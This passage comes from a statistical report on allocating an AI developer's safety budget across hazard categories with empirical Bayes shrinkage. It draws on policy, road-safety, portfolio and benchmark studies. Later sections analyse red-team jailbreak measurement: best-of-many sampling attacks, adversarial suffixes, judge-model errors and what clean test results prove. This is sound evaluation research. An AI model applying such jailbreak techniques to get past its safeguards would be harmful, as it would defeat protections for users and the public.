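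When the method assumed the right family of priors, regret fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of experiments. With 1,000 experiments it could be as low as one ten-thousandth of the standard error of the noise. This is faster than the prior itself can be learned, since the error in the estimated prior falls only as 1/√n. The reason is that two quantities shrink together:

1. The estimated posterior means are off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so only candidates within about that distance of the cutoff can end up on the wrong side of it. The share of wrong choices therefore falls as 1/√n.
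2. A wrongly chosen candidate is almost as good as the one it displaced. The loss from each wrong choice also falls as 1/√n.

Regret is at most about the product of the two, which is proportional to 1/n. Yamin's regret bound uses a similar argument. Households near the cutoff get small transfers, so little is lost if the rule treats them wrongly. A developer who needs to find the most valuable categories can therefore tolerate a rougher prior than one who needs to know how valuable each category is.

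### When the prior has the wrong shape

Coey and Hung also tested a version of their method that wrongly assumed a normal prior, as a developer with ten categories might. The true effects in their simulations included more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. This version still led to better choices than the raw estimates did, even when they doubled and quadrupled the noise, but its regret didn't approach zero as the number of experiments grew. The nonparametric version kept improving, although it had more regret than the version that assumed the right family.

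All of this advantage comes from unequal noise, since with equal noise both rules select the same candidates.

Dimmery and colleagues took the true values for their simulations from real experiments instead of drawing them from a prior. They used 17 Facebook experiments from 2017, each of which compared several versions of a message, such as a request to update an email address. They treated the measured response rates as the truth and simulated new experiments with a fifth as many people. Shrinking each estimate toward its experiment's average with the James–Stein formula reduced the total squared error by about 15% on average and by roughly half in two experiments. It didn't increase the total squared error in any of the 17.

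This test probably understates the benefit of shrinkage a little, because noise makes the measured response rates more spread out than the real ones, and shrinkage helps less when true values are far apart. However, the test measures the accuracy of the estimates, not the value of a budget. Shrinkage improved the estimates for about 85% of the individual message versions, and the versions that lost accuracy were mostly the extreme ones. Shrinkage can therefore make the estimate for an outlier category less accurate with real effects as well as in textbook examples.

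### Short lists

Moon's smallest simulation has 30 policies, three times as many as a developer has categories. But Moon estimates a separate prior for each of the three groups, which have the same proportions as in the real data, so the 30 policies split into about 12 for climate, 8 for children and 10 for adults. The normal version has to estimate five numbers from each group: the average benefit, the average cost, their two variances and their covariance. A developer who works with net benefits alone needs to estimate only a mean and a variance from its ten categories, which is an easier task.

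Dimmery and colleagues tested the effect of list length by taking random subsets of the message versions in their larger experiments. They report that shrinkage improved accuracy with as few as three versions, although their formula shouldn't change the estimates when there are exactly three. With about ten versions, the improvement was close to its maximum. This is slightly more encouraging than the earlier calculation for a normal prior, in which ten categories gave 70% of the possible improvement.

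An example in a proof by Coey and Hung shows why a poorly estimated prior mean does limited damage. The prior variance is 1, and the standard error is 1 for half of the units (the precise ones) and 2 for the other half (the noisy ones). The prior mean therefore gets 50% of the weight in a precise unit's posterior mean and 80% in a noisy unit's. If the planner sets the prior mean too high by 1, the posterior means of precise units rise by 0.5 and those of noisy units by 0.8. This 0.3 difference lets some noisy units near the cutoff displace better ones.

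With ten units, the standard error of the estimated prior mean is about 0.53. A typical error of this size raises the noisy units relative to the precise ones by 0.3 × 0.53, or about 0.16. The posterior means have a standard deviation of 0.71 among the precise units and 0.45 among the noisy ones, so a shift of 0.16 will change few choices. But this calculation, like all the simulations so far, assumes independent errors.

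### Real incomes and shared prediction errors

Yamin's simulation is the least artificial of the four. It uses household surveys from nine African countries, with the poverty line set so that about 40% of people are poor. In each run, Yamin drew 500 households and fitted a regression that predicts consumption from characteristics such as housing, education and possessions. Yamin then used the regression to predict the consumption of the remaining households, and used each rule to divide among them a budget equal to between 3% and 5% of the money needed to bring every poor person up to the line. Yamin repeated this 500 times per country and scored the transfers against the households' reported consumption.

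Both rules started from the same predictions, but empirical Bayes also used their standard errors.

| Average over nine countries | Plug-in | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the attainable gain, if overpaying counts as a mistake | 14.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of the attainable gain, if only shortfalls count | 36.3% | 40.4% |
| Poor people who receive money | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| Budget that closes poverty gaps | 70.1% | 71.8% |
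| Budget paid to poor people beyond what they needed | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Budget paid to people who weren't poor | 19.3% | 19.2% |
| Unspent budget | 0% | 4.3% |

The attainable gain is the improvement that a planner who knew everyone's consumption could achieve with the same budget.

With such a small budget, the cutoff in Yamin's threshold rule is high, so the plug-in rule pays only the households with the largest predicted gaps. Many of those predictions are extreme partly by chance. The plug-in rule paid 3.6% of the population, and a tenth of the recipients each got at least a third of the poverty line. Empirical Bayes reduced the largest transfers, which freed money to pay 6.6% of the population. The 90th-percentile payment among recipients fell by about half.

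Most of the improvement therefore came from avoiding overpayment. Shrinkage hardly changed how much money went to people who weren't poor. Most strikingly, empirical Bayes reached about 1.8 times as many poor people, but this was mainly because it made smaller payments to more people, as the share of the budget that closed poverty gaps rose by less than two percentage points. When Yamin cut the budget for empirical Bayes until both rules closed the same total gap, empirical Bayes needed 6.7% less money.

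The relevant figure for hazards depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each dollar does equal good until a category's need is met, the 6.7% saving is more relevant. If the first dollars do much more good than later ones, spreading the money is worth more. The first row of the table probably overstates the benefit of shrinkage, because it counts overpayment as harmful in itself, whereas extra spending on a safeguard is usually just wasted. The second row has no such penalty, and shrinkage's advantage there falls from ten percentage points to four.

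On the first measure, empirical Bayes did better on average in all nine countries and in 86% of individual runs. On average, it led by 12.2 percentage points in the runs it won and trailed by 3.9 in the runs it lost. It also beat the 20.7% achieved by a plug-in rule that used XGBoost, a more flexible machine learning method. So changing how the planner used simple predictions helped more than switching to a more elaborate prediction method.

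Shrinkage can't make up for missing information, though. In Ethiopia, where the regression explained only 12% of the variation in consumption, both rules did worse than paying nobody, with scores of −21.3% for the plug-in rule and −6.8% for empirical Bayes. In Nigeria, where it explained 48%, they scored 50.0% and 58.7%. The advantage of shrinkage fell as the training sample grew from 250 households to 1,000. A version based on Chen's method, which lets the prior depend on the standard error, did slightly worse than ordinary empirical Bayes but better than the plug-in rule.

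A few results favour concentrating the money. With the smallest budget Yamin tried in Malawi, the plug-in rule performed better because the households with the most extreme predictions really were poor. Averaged over all countries, empirical Bayes reached more of the people below half the poverty line (19.6%, against 12.1%), but gave them slightly less money overall, closing 2.8% of their total gap, against 3.0%. A developer who thinks one category is far more dangerous than the rest should take this seriously, even though the difference is small.

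This is also the only one of the four simulations with correlated errors. All the predictions come from one regression, so if the training sample exaggerates the value of schooling, the predictions will be too high for every educated household. Yamin's method ignores these correlations when it estimates the prior. Adding households increases the effective number of independent predictions only up to a limit, because all the predictions depend on the same few coefficients. Empirical Bayes still performed better, which suggests that it can work even when errors are shared.

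There are two reasons to expect worse results for hazards. First, a regression on many characteristics has several sources of shared error, which affect households differently and partly cancel, while a single judge who scores every hazard category is only one source. Second, Yamin's allocation rule is unusually robust to an error that all units share equally. If every predicted gap is too large by the same amount, the cutoff rises by that amount too, and the transfers don't change as long as the budget is fully spent either way. If a developer instead splits a budget in proportion to the estimates, the same error would generally change the split.

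### Several rounds of allocation

Developers revise their budgets as new test results come in. Dimmery and colleagues simulated a similar process, an experiment run in rounds, where each round's results determine how many people see each message in the next. They used Thompson sampling, a standard method that assigns people to each message in proportion to the probability that it is the best. They computed those probabilities once from raw estimates and once with a prior learned from all the messages. Regret here is the total number of responses lost by not showing everyone the best message from the start.

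By the end of an experiment, shrinkage had typically reduced regret by around 10% compared with the raw estimates. A quarter of the way through, the reduction was smaller, and the two methods were often about equal in the median run. At that stage, shrinkage often showed the best message to fewer people than the raw estimates did, because it spread people across several promising messages (the best four, in one experiment). Spreading people this way made it more likely to identify the best message later. In three experiments, however, its median regret at the end was still a few percentage points worse than that of the raw estimates.

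A developer with an annual budget has only a few rounds, so the early results are more relevant. The developer also gets much weaker feedback, because Facebook sees at once whether a user clicks, but nobody can directly count the attacks a safeguard prevents. So repeated budgeting would probably give shrinkage a smaller extra advantage than these experiments did.

### Ten categories and one judge

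None of the four studies combines a short list with correlated errors. Moon simulated short lists with independent errors, as did Dimmery and colleagues. Yamin simulated correlated errors, but with many households and several sources of error. The combination could be much worse than either condition alone. By the earlier formula, ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 contain only about as much information about the prior as two independent ones.

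These simulations also leave out other features of hazard budgets. Those by Moon and by Coey and Hung gave the planner the correct noise variances, but a developer has to guess how far off its estimates of real-world damage might be. None of the four included a rare category a hundred or a thousand times as severe as the others.

A developer could easily run the missing simulation. It would draw ten true net benefits from a plausible prior, add one random error for each shared judge or attack team and a separate error for each category, and compare the benefit each rule achieves over many repetitions. The prior should sometimes produce one very dangerous outlier. The result will depend heavily on how large the shared errors are relative to the separate ones, so the developer should try several ratios.

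## Tests on real estimates

The true net benefits are unknown in real data, so researchers comparing the two rules need a substitute for them. Some hold out part of the data, apply each rule to the rest, and score the results on the held-out part. Others use later outcomes, such as where cars crash or how investments perform. Empirical Bayes did better than raw estimates in most of these tests. The main exception is investment, where an equal split has been hard for any method to beat.

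### Making two estimates out of one

Setting data aside is easy with thousands of test questions. It is harder for Moon's 127 government policies, which have one estimate each. Moon therefore uses the coupled bootstrap, a technique that turns one noisy estimate into two by adding artificial noise. For an estimate x with standard error σ, the researcher draws a random number z from the standard normal distribution and computes

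training estimate = x + ½σz

test estimate = x − 2σz.

The earlier estimate for fraud was 12, with a standard error of 3. If z is 1, the training estimate is 13.5 and the test estimate is 6. If z is −1, they are 10.5 and 18.

This works because the artificial noise cancels the covariance between the two estimates. Both contain the original error, which gives them a covariance of σ². The artificial noise enters with opposite signs and contributes ½ × (−2) × σ² = −σ². The total is zero, and since all the errors are normal, the test estimate is independent of the training estimate once the true value is fixed. The added noise raises the variance from σ² to 1.25σ² in the training estimate and 5σ² in the test estimate. Putting a random 80% of the original data into the training estimate and the other 20% into the test estimate would give about the same result.

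Each rule sets its spending changes using only the training estimates. The researcher multiplies each change by the test estimate for the same policy and adds up the results. This total is correct on average for any rule, provided the original estimates are unbiased and normal and have the right standard errors. This calculation doesn't require a prior, so it doesn't favour empirical Bayes by assumption.

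A developer could run the same test on hazard categories, but mistakes in the standard errors would distort it. If the true noise variance is s² and the developer believes it is σ², the covariance between the two estimates is s² − σ² instead of zero. When the developer understates the noise, both estimates contain part of the original error, and the plug-in rule scores better than it should because it follows that error. When the developer overstates the noise, the plug-in rule looks worse than it is. Errors shared between categories also remain in both estimates unless the artificial noise has the same correlations. A constant bias from a lenient judge goes into both estimates in full, so the test can't detect it.

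### The 127 policies

Moon's estimates come from two earlier collections of policy studies and cover 52 climate policies, 32 policies for children and 43 for adults. Each policy has an estimated benefit and an estimated net cost per dollar of spending.

The Hope and Lifetime Learners tax credits, which subsidise college tuition in the US, show how a raw estimate can mislead. Their estimated benefit is −42.82, with a standard error of 35, which taken literally means that each dollar spent makes recipients $43 worse off. Their estimated net cost is 4.86, with a standard error of 5.6. With a normal prior, the posterior means are 0.94 for the benefit and 0.86 for the cost. The estimates for a college scholarship in Kalamazoo, Michigan, are more precise and change little, from 1.93 to 1.97 for the benefit and from 1.00 to 0.99 for the cost.

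If the planner values a dollar in the budget at 0.5, the raw net benefit is −42.82 − 0.5 × 4.86 = −45.3 for the tax credits and 1.4 for the scholarship. Under an L2 limit, the plug-in rule cuts the tax credits by about 32 times as much as it increases the scholarship. With posterior means, the net benefits are 0.5 and 1.5, so the planner increases both. If a budget dollar is worth 3, both rules cut the tax credits, but their net benefit is −57 with the raw estimates and −1.6 with the posterior means.

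The coupled bootstrap gave the following changes in welfare, in dollars, for all 127 policies, averaged over 1,000 draws of the artificial noise. Each figure is for an allocation of the size that the limit permits.

| Limit | Value of a budget dollar | Plug-in | Empirical Bayes, normal prior | Empirical Bayes, nonparametric prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.5 | −295 | 46 | 86 |
| L2 | 3 | −418 | 56 | 123 |
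| L∞ | 0.5 | −481 | 362 | 344 |
| L∞ | 3 | −674 | 338 | 410 |

In the third row, where every policy's spending moves by one dollar, the plug-in rule loses $3.80 per policy, and empirical Bayes with a normal prior gains $2.85. Moon attributes the difference partly to noisy policies with low estimated benefits or high estimated costs, which the plug-in rule cuts heavily.

Moon calls these figures descriptive evidence about the rules' relative performance, not precise estimates of welfare gains. This caution is justified, particularly about the size of the losses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an L2 allocation can lose $295 only if the true net benefits of the 127 policies have a root mean square of at least $26 per dollar. Noise seems a likelier explanation for such a large figure than a few policies with enormous effects.

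This noise can be large even for one policy. Under an L∞ limit, if a policy has no true effect and its original estimate is exactly zero, the plug-in rule follows the sign of the artificial noise. The test estimate then always has the opposite sign, and the average score is −1.6 standard errors. If the original estimate is instead two standard errors from zero, the average score is about +2 standard errors. Such scores balance out over many data sets, but Moon has only one. Drawing the artificial noise 1,000 times doesn't balance them out, because the original estimates stay the same. The net benefit of the tax credits has a standard error of about 38, so a single policy like this could shift an L∞ total by −60 or +75. The four rows also use the same 127 estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate studies would be.

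The result would be even less certain with ten hazard categories. Under both limits, the gain grows faster than the noise as policies are added, so the ratio of noise to gain is about 3.6 times as large with 10 policies as with 127.

The test also misses one source of shared error. Moon values the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $193 for every climate policy. If that figure is wrong, 52 estimates are wrong, and the training and test estimates contain the same mistake. A developer who values all cyberattack damage with one rough guess would have the same problem.

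### Dangerous roads

Highway agencies have crash counts for many sites but can afford to repair only some. They usually pick sites with high counts, and the US Federal Highway Administration warns that such sites would probably have fewer crashes in the next period even without repairs. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore tends to overstate the effect of the repairs. Similarly, if a developer adds filters to the categories with the worst red-team results, those results will probably improve in the next round of tests even if the filters do nothing.

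Road engineers have used empirical Bayes for this problem for decades. Washington and Cheng (2005), in *High Risk Crash Analysis*, a report for Arizona's transport department, give the example of a 2-kilometre stretch of rural road that carries 5,000 vehicles a day and had 10 crashes in one year. A regression on traffic gives an average of 4.3 crashes a year for similar stretches. Weighting the count at 40% and the average at 60% gives a posterior mean of 6.6 crashes. If the stretch has 29 crashes in three years, the weight on its own record rises to 67% and the posterior mean is 7.9 a year, compared with a raw average of 9.7.

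Washington and Cheng propose judging a method by the number of later crashes at the sites it selects. In their example, an agency can repair two of 20 randomly chosen sections of main road. The two sections with the most crashes in 2000 had 14 and 12, and together they had 60 crashes in the next two years. Empirical Bayes replaced the section that had 12 crashes with one that had 11, because its length and traffic gave it a higher posterior mean. The two sections it selected then had 63 crashes, the highest total for any two of the 20. Two sections picked at random would have had 26 on average, so the raw counts achieved 92% of the possible improvement over random selection.

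They also ranked the sections by how far each posterior mean exceeded the average for similar roads. The sections this method chose had only 47 later crashes. But later crashes are an unfair test of this method, because they measure how dangerous a section is, and the method is meant to find sections where a repair might prevent crashes. A developer who judged a budget by which hazards remained serious would likewise confuse total harm with net benefit.

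In a larger comparison, Washington and Cheng fitted distributions to crash counts from six Arizona counties, drew 1,000 simulated sites from each, and gave every site 30 years of random crashes. They used one year of data at a time to look for the most dangerous tenth of the sites. Depending on the county, 19% to 59% of the sites selected using raw counts didn't belong in that tenth. With empirical Bayes, the share was 10% to 48%, and it was lower in all six counties.

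This advantage comes largely from the simulation's design, which gave each site its own prior, calculated from that site's crashes in other years. In one worked example, a site's prior mean is its average over all 16 simulated years shown, including years an analyst wouldn't have seen yet. Empirical Bayes therefore used much more data than the raw counts did. If all the sites had shared one prior, the two methods would have selected the same sites, because every site's record was equally long.

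The simulation does show how valuable a good prior for each site can be. Using raw counts averaged over three years led to about as many mistakes as using empirical Bayes with one year of counts. For the least varied set of sites, the error rates were 44% and 48%, respectively. A developer might be able to build such a prior for each hazard category from tests of its earlier models, but only if the new model is similar enough to them.

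In *A comparative analysis of hotspot identification methods*, Montella (2010) compared seven methods using five years of real crash data from the A16, an Italian motorway. Montella tested whether the sites each method selected stayed dangerous and whether its rankings were similar in different periods. Empirical Bayes did best. Raw crash counts did better than several methods with more theoretical appeal, including crashes per unit of traffic, which many agencies use. Weighting crashes by severity gave inconsistent results. Empirical Bayes did slightly worse for severe crashes than for all crashes, probably because severe crashes are rare and their counts are noisier.

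However, a method can pass a consistency test without identifying the most dangerous roads. Ranking roads alphabetically, for example, would give the same order every year. Inconsistent results therefore aren't a reason to ignore severity, but they do support the earlier advice to shrink the rates first and apply severity weights afterwards. Montella also warns that results from one motorway may not hold elsewhere.

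*Comparative Analysis of Empirical Bayes and Bayesian Hierarchical Models in Hotspot Identification* points out that the method, as road engineers use it, also treats the estimated prior as exact and ignores changes in risk over time. Both limits are likely to matter more to a developer, which has few categories from which to estimate a prior and replaces its models much more often than an agency rebuilds its roads.

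### Investment portfolios

Investors also divide a fixed sum using noisy estimates, in their case of asset returns. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared an equal split with 14 other methods, some of which used shrinkage, on seven sets of historical returns. None of the 14 consistently did better than the equal split on later returns, whether scored by return relative to risk or by a measure that also reflected the investor's dislike of risk.

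Part of the reason is that average returns are very hard to estimate. Suppose an asset returns 0.5% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 5%. After ten years of data, the average return has a standard error of 5/√120 = 0.46%, almost as large as the return itself. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with 25 assets, the standard method and its extensions would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal split.

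Correlation makes the problem worse, because investors care about risk as well as expected return. When two assets are equally risky and their returns have correlation ρ, the standard formula invests in them in proportion to

r₁ − ρr₂ and r₂ − ρr₁,

where r₁ and r₂ are their expected returns. Suppose both returns are truly 5, so an equal split is right, but the investor estimates the first at 6. If the returns are uncorrelated, the investor puts 55% into the first asset, which is a small mistake. With a correlation of 0.9, the amounts are in the ratio 1.5 to −0.4. The investor puts 136% of the money into the first asset and finances the excess by betting against the second. Shrinking both estimates halfway toward their average, to 5.75 and 5.25, reduces the first share only to 93%.

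This formula uses the correlations between assets' returns because the investor wants to avoid risk. A developer who wants to minimise expected harm, like Moon's planner, has no such aversion and doesn't use the formula, so a small error in one category's estimate doesn't lead to a huge bet against another. If safeguards overlap, though, spending more on one category reduces the value of spending on the other, and a developer who calculates the best combination from noisy estimates could get similarly extreme results.

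Later papers reported better results for portfolios built from estimates. Kirby and Ostdiek, in *It's All in the Timing* (2012), argued that the 2009 comparison focused on portfolios with unusually high estimation risk and extreme trading. They found that optimised portfolios often did better than an equal split, although trading costs could remove the advantage. Tu and Zhou, in *Markowitz Meets Talmud* (2011), combined optimised portfolios with an equal split, and the combinations beat the equal split in most of their scenarios. This resembles shrinkage, but it moves the allocation toward an equal split instead of adjusting the estimates first.

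The portfolio results therefore only weakly support the plug-in rule, which was among the methods that failed to beat an equal split, and more strongly support including an equal split in any comparison. An equal split also did better than the plug-in rule in the earlier six-category example, and a developer whose estimates are mostly noise may find that posterior means improve on an equal split only slightly.

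### The accuracy of language models by topic

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) uses empirical Bayes to estimate how accurately a language model answers questions on a narrow topic when only a few test questions are available. The method combines the model's score on the topic with a regression prediction based on its scores on other topics.

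The weight on the topic's own score is the usual shrinkage factor, with τ² replaced by the variance of the true accuracies around the regression's predictions. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions on a topic correctly, the regression predicts 50%, and the true accuracies typically differ from the predictions by 10 percentage points. With 10 questions, the score gets 29% of the weight and the combined estimate is 53%. With 200 questions, the score gets 89% and the estimate is 59%.

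Fogliato and colleagues tested this on four small language models of up to about 7 billion parameters. They repeatedly drew small samples from large sets of questions and compared the estimates with the models' accuracy on the full sets. Each set had between 40 and more than 200 groups of questions. On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error of empirical Bayes was on average 30% lower than that of the raw scores and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. A 30% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller.

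Results for questions that required written answers were more mixed:

| Question set | Raw scores | Regression | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | 1.0 | 19.5 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 246.0 | 178.0 | 109.5 |
| TriviaQA | 12.2 | 12.8 | 9.6 |

The figures are mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000. Empirical Bayes more than halved the error on SQuAD2.0 but increased it by 60% on BIG-bench, where the raw scores were already precise and the regression was poor. The increase is small in absolute terms, with the typical error rising from about 3.2 to 4.0 percentage points, but it shows that a bad prior can worsen the estimates for well-measured categories.

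Giving the regression a numerical description of each topic hardly improved its predictions. Most of the useful information came from which model was answering and how confident it was, so in effect the method mostly pulled each topic's score toward the same model's general level. A developer who has no good way to predict one hazard from another may therefore find the average across categories nearly as useful as a more elaborate prior. The method also worked almost as well when Fogliato and colleagues evaluated each model separately.

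The confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than those for the raw scores. They were slightly too narrow, since most contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time, against a target of 95%. A developer who bases a cautious allocation rule on them should allow for this.

These results are early, and the experiment tested only the estimates, without dividing a budget or measuring the value of a better estimate. In the earlier calculation for logarithmic returns, errors of a tenth in every budget share wasted only about half a percent of the budget. At that level of error, a 30% lower squared error would save about 0.15% of the budget. The saving would be larger for noisier estimates, which a developer is likely to have for rare hazards.

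### How close the tests come to a hazard budget

| Test | Number of units | Relation between errors | Standard errors | Substitute for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policies | 127 | Assumed independent, but 52 policies share a carbon price | Calculated from the original studies, and very unequal | The same estimates with artificial noise |
| Dangerous roads | 20 in the Arizona example, hundreds in practice | Mostly separate, apart from influences such as weather | Follow from the crash counts | Later crashes |
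| Portfolios | About two dozen or fewer | Strongly correlated | Calculated from past returns, and very large | Later returns |
| Language models | 40 to more than 200 | Mostly independent, from the random choice of questions | Follow from the number of questions | Scores on the full question set |

The portfolio tests most resemble a developer's situation in the number of units and the strength of the correlations. Shrinkage also did worst in those tests, although much of its poor performance came from a formula that the developer doesn't need. Empirical Bayes did best in tests with more units or with errors that were more independent.

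The road tests have the most convincing substitute for the truth, because later crashes are the harm the agency wants to prevent. For language models, comparing a small sample with the full question set reveals only the errors from having too few questions. If the answer key is wrong, both are wrong in the same way. Red-team results have the same weakness when one judge scores them all, because setting aside some attack attempts for testing wouldn't expose that judge's mistakes.

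A developer could run a better test by paying two teams, with different judges, to test the same categories separately. It would use one team's estimates to divide a hypothetical budget under each rule, score the allocations with the other team's estimates, and then swap the teams. Errors specific to one team or judge would no longer make the plug-in rule look good, and the developer wouldn't need to know how large those errors are. Both teams' results would still depend on the same guesses about attack frequency and damage unless each team made its own. With ten categories, a single comparison would be very noisy, so the developer would have to repeat it on several models before trusting the result.

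## What red-team estimates measure, and how their errors are related

Shrinkage is based on the equation x = θ + error, and assumes that each estimate is right on average, that the noise variances are known, that errors in different categories are independent, and that all the estimates share a scale. Red-team data violate all four assumptions to some degree. Some violations only make shrinkage less precise, but others lead a developer to divide the budget wrongly whether it uses posterior means or raw estimates.

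### What counts as a success

Two attack success rates can estimate different probabilities. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's open model Llama 2. One attack varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and had a success rate of 89%. The other adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and had a rate of 31%. These rates can't show which attack works better, because the original researchers generated 392 responses per request for the first attack and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, but generated only one response per request for the second. If every response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

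Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 fifty times at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) had an 88% success rate on that model, although that study used a different judge.

The same thing could happen between hazard categories. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success for both cyberattack and biological misuse. If an automated attacker gets 50 tries at each cyberattack request while scarce experts get one try at each biology request, the measured success rates will be 64% and 2%. The standard errors won't show that the gap comes from the number of tries, and empirical Bayes will treat it as a real difference between the hazards.

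Some requests may also not break the policy they are meant to test. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a study that reported success rates above 80% for "Political Activities" on two OpenAI models. They found that one of the ten requests in that category clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A developer relying on that rate would spend part of its safety budget to stop its model from answering questions that its own rules allow.

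### Errors made by the judge

A judge makes two kinds of mistake. Write α for the true success probability, TPR for the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR for the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected attack success rate as

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates average 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless responses from one system, and 76% and 16% from the other. A comparison between systems or hazards can therefore be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both.

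False alarms matter most when true successes are rare. With a true rate α of 1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%, the measured rate is 3.9%, and about three quarters of the recorded successes are false alarms. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the measured rate would rise only to 4.7%.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition or left the decision to the judge model. The team then applied eight automatic judges from these papers to the same set of responses, which contained 520 responses to harmful requests from each of two Llama models under the same attack. One researcher also labelled these responses by hand.

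| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The other six judges put the two models within one percentage point of each other, but the two judges in the table rank them in opposite order. A rate of 5% from 520 responses has a standard error of about one percentage point, but that doesn't include variation between judges, and another judge might report 1.9% or 7.7%. Changing the cutoff on a five-point harm scale also moved one judge's rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

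The judges' mistakes cluster by category, which is the most important finding for a budget. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the human annotator found for Llama 3, and 14 of those were responses to requests for misinformation. A developer using this classifier would spend too little on misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator had not counted as successes. Nearly all were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, so a developer using OpenAI Moderation would spend more on weapons partly because its model refuses to discuss them. These results come from one annotator, one attack and two old models, so the error sizes may not carry over to current systems.

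Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, found that across twelve models, an automatic judge agreed less with a human when the attack success rate was higher (a correlation of −0.96). Pal rechecked only about 80 replies per model, and the most vulnerable models were also mostly the smallest ones, which often gave confused answers. If the pattern also holds across hazard categories, which Pal didn't test, the categories with the highest attack success rates have the least reliable estimates.

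High agreement with humans doesn't make a judge safe to use uncorrected. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations of judges that score on a numeric scale. For many measures of agreement, false findings were most common when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate the judge's bias. In its simplest form,

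corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses − (judge's rate − human rate, both on the labelled responses).

Suppose a judge flags 10% of 500 responses about fraud as successes. A human labels 50 of the 500 and finds four successes where the judge found six, because the judge raised three false alarms and missed one success. The estimated bias is 4 points, so the corrected rate is 6%. The correction has a standard error of about 4 points, so it replaces a hidden bias with sampling noise of a known size. This helps a developer who uses posterior means, because shrinkage reduces sampling noise. The developer should label a separate sample for each category, because one pooled correction would add the same error to every estimate and miss the clustering that Wan and colleagues found.

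### Counts of zero

The noise variance of an observed success rate is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of independent attempts. The developer doesn't know p, and substituting the observed rate gives a badly wrong variance when that rate is zero. If none of 50 attempts succeeds, the estimated variance is zero, the shrinkage factor in the normal model is 1, and the developer keeps an estimate of zero as if it were exact.

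A beta distribution makes a better prior for counts. Under a Beta(a, b) prior, which has a mean of a/(a + b), the posterior mean after k successes in n attempts is

(a + k)/(a + b + n).

A Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect as a + b earlier attempts with a successes. Beta(1, 49), for example, has a mean of 2% and counts as 50 attempts. After 0 successes in 50 attempts, the posterior mean is 1/100 = 1%, while the plug-in estimate is 0%. After 3 in 50, the posterior mean is 4/100 = 4%, while the plug-in estimate is 6%. If two categories had these results and were otherwise alike, the plug-in rule would give the whole budget to the second, while the posterior-mean rule would give a fifth of it to the first.

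### How much a clean result proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how far a test without any harmful responses should change a developer's beliefs. Suppose the true harm rate is either p or half of p. The probability of seeing no harm in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − p/2)ⁿ in the second. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

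[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The table applies this to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, for a developer who initially considers both rates equally likely.

| Higher rate (p) | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the higher rate afterwards | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

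Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. A clean result on 520 prompts provides 3.8 bits at a harm rate of 1%, but only 0.375 bits at 0.1%. So a test of this size is adequate for common harms but barely changes beliefs about rare ones.

A single harmful response can be evidence for the lower of two possible rates. At a rate of 1%, the developer expects about five harmful responses in 520, and at 0.5%, two or three. Finding exactly one therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.15. When the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, finding exactly one multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54.

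For rare harms, the posterior mean depends heavily on the shape of the prior. After 0 successes in 520 attempts, a Beta(1, 49) prior gives a posterior mean of 0.18%. A Beta(0.1, 4.9) prior, which has the same mean of 2% but allows for more variation between categories, gives 0.02%. Ten categories are too few to determine which prior is right, and the choice changes the estimated rate by a factor of nine.

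More discriminating tests help more than longer ones. Suppose a team of experts would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A failed campaign would then provide 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team would succeed 90% of the time against either model, a failed campaign would provide no evidence either way. Kaur therefore recommends measuring a team's success rate against a model known to have the dangerous capability, a rate developers rarely report. A campaign counts as one trial even if the experts send a hundred messages, because each message depends on the answers to earlier ones.

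Ordinary prompt sets also contain fewer independent trials than prompts, since testers often write many variants of one request. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)r,

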